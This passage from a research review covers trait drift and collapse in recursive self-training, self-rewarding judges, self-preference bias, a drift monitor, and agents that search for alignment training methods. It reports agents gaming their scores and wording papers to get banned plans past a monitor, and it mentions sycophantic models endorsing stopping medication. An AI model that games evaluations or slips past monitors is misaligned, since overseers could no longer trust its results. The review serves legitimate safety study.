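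In the supervised fine-tuning experiments, each generation answered ordinary requests for advice, and a fresh copy of the original model learned from the answers. Traits rarely grew stronger, and small changes in the setup could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism increased strongly in one series with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per generation, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Larger datasets preserved traits better but didn't amplify them. With enough data, bliss stayed at roughly the same level for at least 20 generations.

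Roe and colleagues then tried to reproduce the cases of growth with new random seeds. When they reused the original seeded model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the seeded model, the trait grew in only one of 170. The second figure makes growth look more fragile than it is, because the retrained model often failed to acquire the trait in the first place. Increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 18 was enough to take a model from hardly showing hopelessness to showing it very strongly.

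The second kind of training used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate the way model-written text enters pretraining data. Each model continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and the next generation trained on the results. A trait grew in 12 of 270 runs, or about 4%. Five of these cases involved bliss, five involved pessimism about NVIDIA, and two involved misalignment. In the clearest examples, the trait grew with 30 documents per generation but not with 50, though in some cases growth still occurred after changes to the batch size and learning rate.

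DPO gave a very different result. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the newest model and the rejected answer from the original. Under continued training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct became steadily more superstitious or blissful over a wide range of settings, in some runs nearly reaching the maximum score. Misanthropy increased moderately and misalignment very little. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth almost disappeared except with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the score stopped rising after the second round.

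### Why preferring the newest answers makes a trait grow

Training a model to imitate its own answers pulls it in no particular direction on average. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$, and let $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ be the change in weights that would make that answer more likely. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = 0$$

Under continued supervised fine-tuning, the learner starts each round identical to the model that wrote the data. If the data are a fair sample of that model's answers, the pulls toward different answers cancel out on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1. At first, only random variation in the sample changes the learner, and this effect shrinks with more data.

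DPO also uses the rejected answers. At the start of a round under continued training, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_{j-1}}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_0}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

and the learner $\pi$ is still the same as $M_{j-1}$. The first term is therefore zero. The second isn't, because the original model's answers aren't a fair sample of the learner's. What remains is a push away from whatever the original model would have said. If the learner is already a little more superstitious than the original, the push makes it more so, and the next round starts from further away.

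While the gap is small, each round widens it in proportion to its current size, so the change compounds. If each round added 30% of the current gap, a gap of 5 points would grow to about 41 points after eight rounds. The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't prevent this, because the reference model moves too.

Under reset, the learner starts each round as the original model, so the effect of the rejected answers averages to zero. The preferred answers still move it toward the previous generation. If training is similar each time, it ends up about as far from the original model as the previous generation did.

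The formula increases any trait that distinguishes the learner from the original model, good or bad. When Roe and colleagues took the rejected answers from the model two generations back instead of the original, superstitious optimism still grew reliably, so comparisons between recent versions can also make a trait grow.

Continued supervised fine-tuning mostly fit the first formula. The document version produced no significant growth. Hopelessness grew in some continued runs with a few dozen examples per round, but it grew about as often in runs with reset. Reusing the seeded model reproduced the growth in 16 of 30 continued runs and 20 of 30 runs with reset, so continuing from the previous weights didn't cause the growth.

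The experiment was set up so that the newest model's answer always won, to simulate users who consistently prefer the latest model. It shows what such a preference would do, but a judge that compared the answers on their merits might not have that preference.

### Change of character and loss of quality

A trait score can rise because a model's character has changed or only because its writing has become incoherent. By the last generation, one superstitious model had almost the highest possible score for the trait, but its answers were mostly repeated lucky emojis. Some of the hopeless models repeated apologies endlessly. Roe and colleagues found that when traits grew under supervised fine-tuning or document training, the models generally became much less coherent. They suggest that this trade-off is a natural safeguard. Developers would be unlikely to release such incoherent models.

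The safeguard is weaker for traits that suit fluent prose. In the runs where sycophancy grew, the models kept writing readable, if repetitive, praise. They called it brave to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils, and never advised against it. Under continued DPO, coherence scores also stayed fairly high in most runs. The clearest sign of damage was much shorter sentences by the fourth round. The models' choice of next words became more varied as the trait grew, and narrowed only in the runs that later became incoherent.

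A model's quality can also fall without any change in the trait under study. When Tang and colleagues trained their students for longer, the students became worse at predicting ordinary text. Control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model deteriorated in much the same way but didn't acquire the preference. Comparing the two groups separates the preference the teacher passed on from the damage done by the extra training, and experiments on character over generations need a similar control.

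Roe and colleagues' results are good evidence that imitation alone doesn't usually make traits compound. They are less informative about slow drift in a large pipeline, because the experiments used small datasets, exaggerated traits and only 12 test questions per trait. The researchers also used a 15-point threshold, so they would not have counted a model that became five points more sycophantic and stayed there.

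### Model collapse and accumulated data

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that successive generations of models trained on model-written text first lose rare content and later decline in quality. They called this model collapse. In their language-model experiments, the models were repeating phrases within ten generations.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this depends on throwing the old data away. If each generation trains on the original human data plus everything the models have written since, collapse doesn't occur. A simple calculation shows why keeping old data helps so much. Suppose each generation learns the average strength of some trait from its training data, and every new batch of data adds a random error with variance $v$. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up to a variance of $nv$ after $n$ batches. If the batches accumulate, the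 $k$th one makes up only $1/k$ of the data, so the variance is

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,v$$

After 20 batches, the variance is $20v$ with replacement and $1.6v$ with accumulation.

Accumulation is less effective against a consistent push. If the first batch is accurate and each of the next 19 shifts the trait by 0.01 in the same direction, the total shift is 0.19 with replacement and 0.026 with accumulation. The shift with accumulation keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Training on all the accumulated data also becomes expensive. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that later work found a slow decline when each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of that data.

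### When the random draws repeat

Some of the rapid change in recursive training may have had a more mundane cause. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced it to the random numbers that a program uses to choose each word. The paper studied vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. At each step, vLLM gives every possible token $v$ a random draw $q_v$ and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to draw, $p_v/q_v$. A random seed fixes the sequence of draws, so if a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every request in the batch gets the same draws.

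A token with probability $p$ and a draw of $x$ then wins in about this share of requests where it has that probability:

$$w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

Averaged over all possible draws, a token is chosen in exactly a share $p$ of requests, so independent draws introduce no bias. But a token with a probability of 10% and a lucky draw of 0.05 is chosen in 64% of requests. The next generation learns from those answers and gives the token a higher probability. If the same seed is used again, the token gets the same draw, and at a probability of 20% it would be chosen in 82% of requests.

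Liu and Han tested the effect of sharing a seed within a batch separately from the effect of reusing it in every generation. The table shows the fraction of four-word sequences that were distinct in StableLM-2-1.6B's text after three generations of retraining from its original weights. This fraction started at 0.98 or higher in every case.

| | Same seeds in every generation | New seeds in every generation |
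|---|---|---|
| One seed for the whole batch | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| A separate seed for each request | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the combination caused the rapid loss. It reduced the fraction to between 0.045 and 0.38 in seven models from five families, while all seven stayed at 0.98 or above when every request had its own fresh seed. Using a new shared seed for each generation was mostly safe, but in two of three longer chains one phrase eventually spread, reaching 15% of the texts in one chain and 30% in the other.

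The models also learned the repeated phrases. After three generations with a repeated seed, one phrase appeared in every text that StableLM-2-1.6B produced. When Liu and Han gave each request a separate seed, the same weights still produced it in 46% of texts. A researcher could easily mistake such a phrase for a taste the model had developed, although it began as an accident of the random number generator.

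It isn't clear how many earlier results this affects. Liu and Han found the pattern in one published project, where about three quarters of the training texts in one released batch appeared 54 to 60 times each. They didn't re-examine that project's conclusions or check which other reports of rapid collapse used repeated seeds. In their own experiments, the effect didn't appear when they made sampling less random by lowering the temperature to 0.7.

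### What remained with independent draws

With a separate seed for every request, five of the eight models in *Break Step* still drifted slowly. After three generations, their text was between a third harder and twice as hard for another language model to predict. The other three became incoherent, producing strings of symbols, lists of unrelated words or sudden changes of language. Counting distinct word sequences didn't reveal the problem because their texts still differed from one another. For StableLM-2-1.6B, it made no difference whether each generation started from the original weights or the previous generation's. This agrees with Roe and colleagues' finding that continued training adds little when the learner only imitates.

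Liu and Han also trained eight small models on a shared pool of their own writing, again with a separate seed for each request. Over five generations, the rate of very common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. No model began repeating itself, but their texts often turned into chains of loosely related words toward the end. All eight models changed in nearly the same direction, and the change slowed considerably between the fifth and tenth generations.

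Replacing part of the pool with fresh human writing slowed this drift but did not change its direction. After five generations, models whose pool was a quarter human text were about 0.7 generations behind similar models without it, and models whose pool was half human text were about 1.7 generations behind. This effect is weaker than the one accumulation has in theory, but the human writing was general web text and books and had not been chosen to counteract this drift.

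## Experiments in which a judge selects what the next generation learns

A judge that picks which of a model's answers go into training can shift a trait only if the answers differ in that trait and the judge tends to favor answers with more of it or less of it. Researchers can measure both before training, and a small project in 2026 used these measurements to forecast where a trait would end up. Earlier experiments with self-judging models mostly measured helpfulness rather than character, but they show how repeated rounds of judging and training work and why they tend to stall.

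### One model as writer, judge and learner

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a single model answer prompts, score its own answers and train on the results. They started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of graded answers. A model wrote the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers as people had. They called the resulting model $M_1$.

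A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts. $M_1$ answered each prompt four times and graded every answer three times, giving up to five points for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest average scores became the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. Training $M_1$ on 3,964 of these pairs produced $M_2$. $M_2$ then repeated the process, and training it on 6,942 pairs produced $M_3$. This is continued training with a judge that changes every generation. In the one-number model, runaway growth is possible under this arrangement.

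| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with people's rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| $M_2$ | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| $M_3$ | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and model judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, so some of the measured improvement may come from longer answers. The researchers themselves also compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and found the same trend. A few abilities declined. For example, the score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 57.5 for $M_1$ to 53.1 for $M_3$.

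The model became a better judge as well as a better writer, but most of the improvement in its judging came from human data. Before it saw any grading examples, the fine-tuned model agreed with people's rankings 65.1% of the time. Training on the examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-judging added only three more percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues did no safety evaluation and called their results preliminary. They describe three iterations, but the first was ordinary fine-tuning on the seed data, so the model judged its own training data only twice.

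### Why the gains run out

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same method for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. On the benchmark Yuan and colleagues used, the win rate rose from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. On two other benchmarks, scores peaked in the third round and fell slightly in the fourth, though at least one of these drops was within the margin of error.

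Meanwhile, the preferred and rejected answers became more alike. By an outside model's scoring, the gap in quality between them shrank ninefold. This matters because the DPO update for one pair is proportional to

$$(1-\sigma(\hat r))\left[\nabla\log\pi(y^+|q) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-|q)\right]$$

where $\hat r$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. If the two answers are nearly identical, the bracket is close to zero and the model barely changes, whatever the judge prefers.

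*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that length-corrected win rates fell in the third round, both for its own method and for a version in which a model judged the answers. It used the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed. Self-rewarding methods also do poorly on mathematics, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). One proposed improvement, Meta-Rewarding, has the model also grade its own judgments and train on those grades. The reason, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is that the writer learns to exploit the judge if the judge stops improving while the writer continues to.

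Wang and colleagues preserved the training signal by reusing answers from the original model. When the original model's worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst, they used the original model's answer as the rejected one. They also took some preferred answers from a temporary model that had been trained further. The win rate reached 29.4% after two rounds, and most of the gain came from using the original model's answers.

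That change makes the method more like the continued DPO in which Roe and colleagues saw traits compound, because training again pushes the learner away from how the original model would have answered. The loss of contrast that stops a self-judging loop from improving would also stop it from changing character, so a developer who restores the contrast may also allow character to drift. Wang and colleagues tested instruction-following, mathematics, coding and knowledge, not character, so nobody knows whether their models drifted more.

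Self-judging doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with a separate model trained to grade answers, a 6-billion-parameter grader did about as well as the self-judge, and a 13-billion-parameter grader did clearly better.

### A proof that self-rewarding works, and what it leaves out

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a more optimistic theory. They prove that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over rounds of self-rewarding. Their measure of a poor start is

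$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*|q)}\right]$$

where $y^*$ is the model's most likely answer to prompt $q$. A model that gives its favourite answer only 10% of the time has a $\kappa$ of 10, and a fully confident model has a $\kappa$ of 1.

The reward in this theory is the log-probability that the model already gives to an answer, so training on it makes the model more confident. If the penalty for moving away from the current model has a strength of 1, an ideal update squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model starts out giving a flattering answer 60% of the time and a frank one 40%, the probability of the flattering answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

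The model's initial leaning therefore decides the outcome, however uncertain the model was at first. This is a reasonable way to improve when the most likely answer is usually right, as it often is in arithmetic. For character, it would turn a mild habit into a fixed one. The theorem doesn't cover a judge that reads an answer and compares it with written criteria, as Yuan and colleagues' model did. Such a judge could prefer an answer that the model rarely gives.

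### Self-preference

A judge may favour its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own texts above texts that people considered equally good. When fine-tuning made a model better or worse at recognising its own writing, this preference grew or shrank roughly in proportion.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, general knowledge and coding questions with checkable answers. They looked at cases where either the judge or a rival model had answered correctly, but not both. On mathematics questions, when the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of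 the time.

Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism. If a model gets a question wrong, it probably can't judge anybody's answer to that question well. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations with a simple swap. They first measured how strongly a judge voted for its own wrong answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again:

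$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{votes for its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's wrong answer})$$

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the largest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%. The swap lowered this by 19.3 percentage points, so poor judgement on hard questions accounted for about two thirds of the apparent bias. The drop was only 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the comparison, and it rose steadily with model size. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less inclined to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after the swap. The results were similar when the replacement had to give the same wrong answer as the judge.

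This is the best evidence so far that earlier studies exaggerated self-preference, but it also suggests that the problem is real in some large models. Researchers can't easily repeat the test for honesty or tact, because it requires an independent way to know which answer is worse.

### When self-preference would affect a loop

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge generated every candidate itself, so a general bias towards its own work couldn't favour one candidate over another. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to how predictable a judge finds the wording. A judge that preferred predictable wording would favour the model's most characteristic answers, and the loop would behave somewhat like the one in Fu and colleagues' theory.

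The bias matters more when outside answers compete with the model's own. If people add frank answers to correct a flattering model, a self-preferring judge may reject those answers in favour of the model's usual style, and little of the corrective data would then reach training.

Self-preference also matters when a judge decides whether an answer is good enough. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that mark each criterion as met or not met, as SIGMA's frozen self-judge did. Even when a program could check the criteria, judges were in some cases over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed answer if it was their own. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

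Judges can also favour models trained on their own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of a small model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those three models judge the students against one another. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other student's teacher is. Its win rate with its own teacher is then 20% higher than its average of 50%. Li and colleagues averaged this figure over both students in a pair. For GPT-4o and Gemini it was about 24% with one type of student and 28% with another, but for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was close to zero. The bias grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher.

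A developer who uses the first generation to audit the fifth could therefore get too favourable a result, even though the auditor's weights never changed, because the fifth generation learned from text written by the auditor or its descendants. An auditor from another developer is safer, provided that it hasn't trained on much of the same model-written text.

### The breeder's equation and the Price equation

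In 2026, a five-week project by a single author used two equations from genetics to follow a value from one generation to the next, which none of these experiments did.

Animal breeders have long needed to predict how much a trait will change if they breed only from certain animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a herd gives 20 litres of milk a day on average and a farmer breeds only from cows that average 26. The difference of 6 litres is the selection differential, $S$. If the next generation averages 22 litres, the response, $R$, is 2 litres. The breeder's equation relates them:

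$$R = h^2 S$$

The heritability, $h^2$, is one third here. The rest of the advantage came from things such as better feed, which the cows didn't pass on.

The Price equation is more general. It describes how the average of any trait changes in any population where some members leave more descendants than others:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

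Here $z$ is a member's trait score, $w$ is its number of descendants, and $\Delta z$ is how far its descendants' scores differ from its own. The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of imperfect copying.

In a self-training loop, the members are candidate answers, and $w$ is 1 if the judge keeps an answer and 0 if not. The first term is then the average score of the kept answers minus the average score of all the candidates, which is $S$. The second term is any change in the average score that arises because the model trains on the kept answers but doesn't reproduce them perfectly.

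### Spread and agreement

The author fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to have one of two values. One version was trained to gamble, and its score was the share of its answers that picked the risky option. The other was trained to write insecure code. A frozen copy of the base model scored, from 0 to 1, how insecure its answers were to three questions about its own coding habits.

In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it rated highest. The model then trained on those two. A separate set of prompts measured the value again before the next round. Different runs used different judges, candidates and alternatives.

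Two measurements determine $S$ in this scheme. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the six answers' value scores. *Agreement* is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. A judge that always prefers the riskier answer has an agreement of 1, one that always prefers the safer answer has −1, and one whose preferences have nothing to do with risk has 0. The prediction is

$$\text{next value} \approx \text{average of the six candidates} + \text{spread} \times \text{agreement}$$

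Geneticists would normally multiply the last term by the intensity of selection, which depends on the share they keep. For the best two of six, the intensity is about 0.95 if the judge's scores follow a bell curve, so leaving it out makes little difference. The prediction also assumes a heritability of 1, meaning that the trained model's answers match the kept answers on average.

The table shows one round with invented numbers. The model answers a question about its coding habits, and the judge ranks the answers from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

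| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecurity score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Judge's rank | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The average score is 0.5 and the spread is 0.22. The judge slightly favours insecure answers, with an agreement of 0.45, so the predicted shift is 0.22 × 0.45, or about 0.10. The judge keeps C and F, which average 0.6. The actual shift is therefore also 0.10, and the model should score about 0.6 in the next round.

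The judge scored answer C highest, and C is less insecure than average. The judge may be scoring only clarity and still shift a trait that it doesn't score, as the image classifier did in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment.

The value would reach its maximum in five rounds if spread and agreement stayed the same, but spread has to fall as the answers become more alike. For a yes-or-no choice such as taking a gamble, spread is at most 0.5 when half the answers are risky, 0.3 when 90% are, and 0.1 when 99% are. The same loss of spread limits Wang and colleagues' models, whose preferred and rejected answers became too similar for the models to learn anything from them.

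### How good the forecasts were

Over 340 rounds, the average score of the kept answers predicted the model's next score with a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 when assuming no change. The product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set of candidates.

The more useful test forecast the whole run from measurements taken in the first round. Its mean error in predicting the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The error rose only slightly with distance, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the movement came in the first rounds, after which runs levelled off.

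Assuming no change is an easy baseline to beat when most runs move a long way. The final values had a standard deviation of 0.370 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many runs must have finished near one end of the scale. Much of the forecast's success probably came from predicting which end. That is still useful to a developer, who could find out before training whether a judge will make a model more reckless.

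The author then added random variation to the forecast at three points: measuring the value, the judge's picks, and the result of training. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as real ones (1.22 times per run, compared with 1.20), and their final values were about as spread out. The forecast also gave a range for each run that was meant to contain the final value 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 89% of the time, so they were a little too wide, which is safer than being too narrow. The author based the amount of random variation on errors measured in these same experiments, so the ranges might fit a new set-up less well.

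Most of the remaining error arose because agreement changed during a run. A judge's agreement depends on the answers it is given, and training changes those answers. For example, a judge that favours detailed answers might at first favour caution, because the cautious answers are more detailed. Once every answer is detailed, the judge must choose on another basis, which might favour risk. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, such changes moved some models up the scale and others down.

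So a judge can change a trait a lot without having a stable preference about it, and repeating the same loop can give opposite results. If a developer ran the loop once and the model became more cautious, they would have weak grounds for expecting the same result next time.

### Two interventions

Two interventions, each tried only once, changed the course of a run. In the first run, the candidates had become so alike that the value had stopped moving. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the value began to move again in the direction the judge favoured. In the second, a model had climbed nearly to the top of the risk scale with the base model as judge. Replacing that judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer reversed the trend.

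Both results fit the equation, but a single trial of each method can't show how reliable it is. The first result also shows why it matters where outside data enters the loop. In the theory of retraining on selected data, real examples go straight into the training set and keep the model near its starting point. In the first experiment, the judge had to select the base model's answers before they could enter the training set, so they gave the judge more to choose from without limiting how its choices could change the model. If the judge has bad preferences, adding variety at that stage could make the outcome worse.

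The evidence covers two small models, short runs and two values, and one of those values was only the model's description of its own coding. All the training was supervised fine-tuning on the kept answers, so the same simple rule may not work for DPO or reinforcement learning.

### SAHOO and the measurement of drift

A developer could also let a loop run and stop it when the model has changed too much. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor that does this for recursive self-improvement. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles per task.

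In each cycle of the procedure Sahoo and colleagues describe, the model answers a task, and the system evaluates the answer and prompts the model for a better one, pointing out any rules the last answer broke. They call the result an improved model, but they describe no change to its weights. Feedback on one answer accumulates over the cycles, so the experiment is about revising text, not training a model, and is at best indirect evidence about character across generations.

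Their main measure, the Goal Drift Index, compares each new answer with the model's first:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}}$$

The semantic part measures the distance between numerical representations of the two answers' meaning. The distributional part applies a similar comparison to collections of recent answers, the structural part compares features such as length and the use of lists, and the lexical part compares word frequencies. The weights came from a small calibration set of answers that people had labelled as drifted or not. An index above 0.44 stops the process.

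| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Quality rose in all three areas, though only slightly in truthfulness. Sahoo and colleagues credit their safeguards with keeping drift low and suggest that it would probably have been higher without them. However, they never ran the process without the safeguards, so the index might have stayed below 0.44 anyway.

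Some of the reported figures also conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, both times with a count of 173 out of 189, which matches 91.5%. The paper also defines a ratio of quality gained to drift and reports 0.60 for truthfulness, but dividing the average gain by the average drift gives about 0.07. A different way of averaging over tasks could explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

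Even with correct figures, the index would be a poor measure of values. Suppose a model first tells someone not to stop taking their medication, then in a later cycle tells them to go ahead, in almost the same words. The word frequencies and layout would hardly change, and the two representations of meaning might also be close, so the index could stay near zero. If the model kept its advice but turned a paragraph into a bulleted list twice as long, the structural part alone could add as much as 0.21, nearly half the threshold for stopping the process. The index also doesn't distinguish a correction from a new mistake, since both move the answer away from the first one.

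The explicit rules are a better idea. Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims, which are both much closer to character than changes in vocabulary are. The average drift index for truthfulness stayed well below its limit while these violations occurred. But explicit rules catch only the faults somebody thought to write down. A rule against dishonesty also needs a judge to apply it, so it is subject to all the problems that judges have.

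Comparing every answer with the first one, rather than the previous one, is also sensible, because many small steps then add up to a visible change. But as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, distance from the starting point doesn't show whether the starting point was good. If the original model was misaligned, a low score would only mean that it had stayed misaligned.

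## Experiments in which models design the training or rewrite the principles

AI agents can now find training methods that reduce particular faults in other models, as long as people supply the tests that define those faults. In the experiments described so far, people chose the training method, even when a model wrote the data and graded the answers. Several 2026 studies let agents choose the method too, but kept the standard for judging the models fixed. Models that rewrite the principles change that standard, and there is much less evidence on this.

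### Agents that search for training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built teams of research agents from Claude Opus 4.8. Each team worked on one fault in one small model. The agents received a description of the fault, the names of three to five benchmarks that measure it, the model's starting scores and a list of rules, but none of the test questions.

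Four agents first surveyed the existing methods, and five others then did the research in parallel. In each attempt, a research agent read the survey and its teammates' results, searched the web, chose a method and described it in a short paper before testing it. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the trained model and posted the score to the whole team. Each run lasted up to 48 hours, and nine of the ten teams tried between 151 and 221 methods.

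The score on each benchmark $b$ is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

If a method raises the share of test cases in which a model holds to the truth from 40% to 70%, it closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, rather than the 40% an ordinary average would give. The program also disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

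| Fault | What the model does wrong | Model trained | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
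| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
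| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never knew about. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also ran Petri, an automated audit that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better on almost every fault. This is good evidence that the training changed behaviour, not just test scores. But when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement didn't generalise, so the results depended a lot on the people who chose the tests.

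The rules barred the agents from training the small model on text from Opus 4.8 or any other stronger model, which closes the main route by which a supervisor's unnoticed habits could pass to the small model. About three quarters of the methods instead used the small model's own answers. For sycophancy, nearly all of them had the model write answers that resisted the user's mistaken belief, then trained it on those answers. Although the small model supplied much of its own training data, an outside model designed the process, and the benchmarks provided a standard that didn't change as the small model changed. In the one-number model, $g$ would be close to zero.

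Chen and colleagues do not report any round in which a model trained this way went on to supervise another. The 150 or so attempts at each fault all started from the same untrained model, so they were a search for one good generation rather than a series of successive generations.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, and the agents' best method closed 67%. For sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

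The people had one attempt each and never saw a score, while the agents saw their scores after every attempt and could fix whatever had gone wrong. The geometric mean probably increased the agents' advantage, because an idea that helped on most benchmarks but failed on one scored zero, and its human author could not find out and fix it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both preserved the model's capabilities and scored above zero.

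The best of many noisy scores is also partly due to luck. If a team tried 150 equally good methods and the scoring noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top method would score about 8 points above its true level on average. That could account for some of the lead on sycophancy but very little of the lead on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

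Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help either. The 30 runs that began with one did about as well as the 30 that didn't. But the agents could drop the idea once they had given it a fair try, and both groups had read the same survey of human research, so the test is weak evidence on whether agents could manage without human ideas altogether.

### Cheating, and who looked for it

Opus 4.8 also reviewed the agents' records afterwards, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or worded their papers to get a banned plan past the monitor. None of the flagged methods became the reported result for any fault.

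The true rate could be higher, since the reviewer was the same model as the agents and might overlook whatever they would consider acceptable. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or choose only its luckiest runs.

### A model that trains a stronger relative

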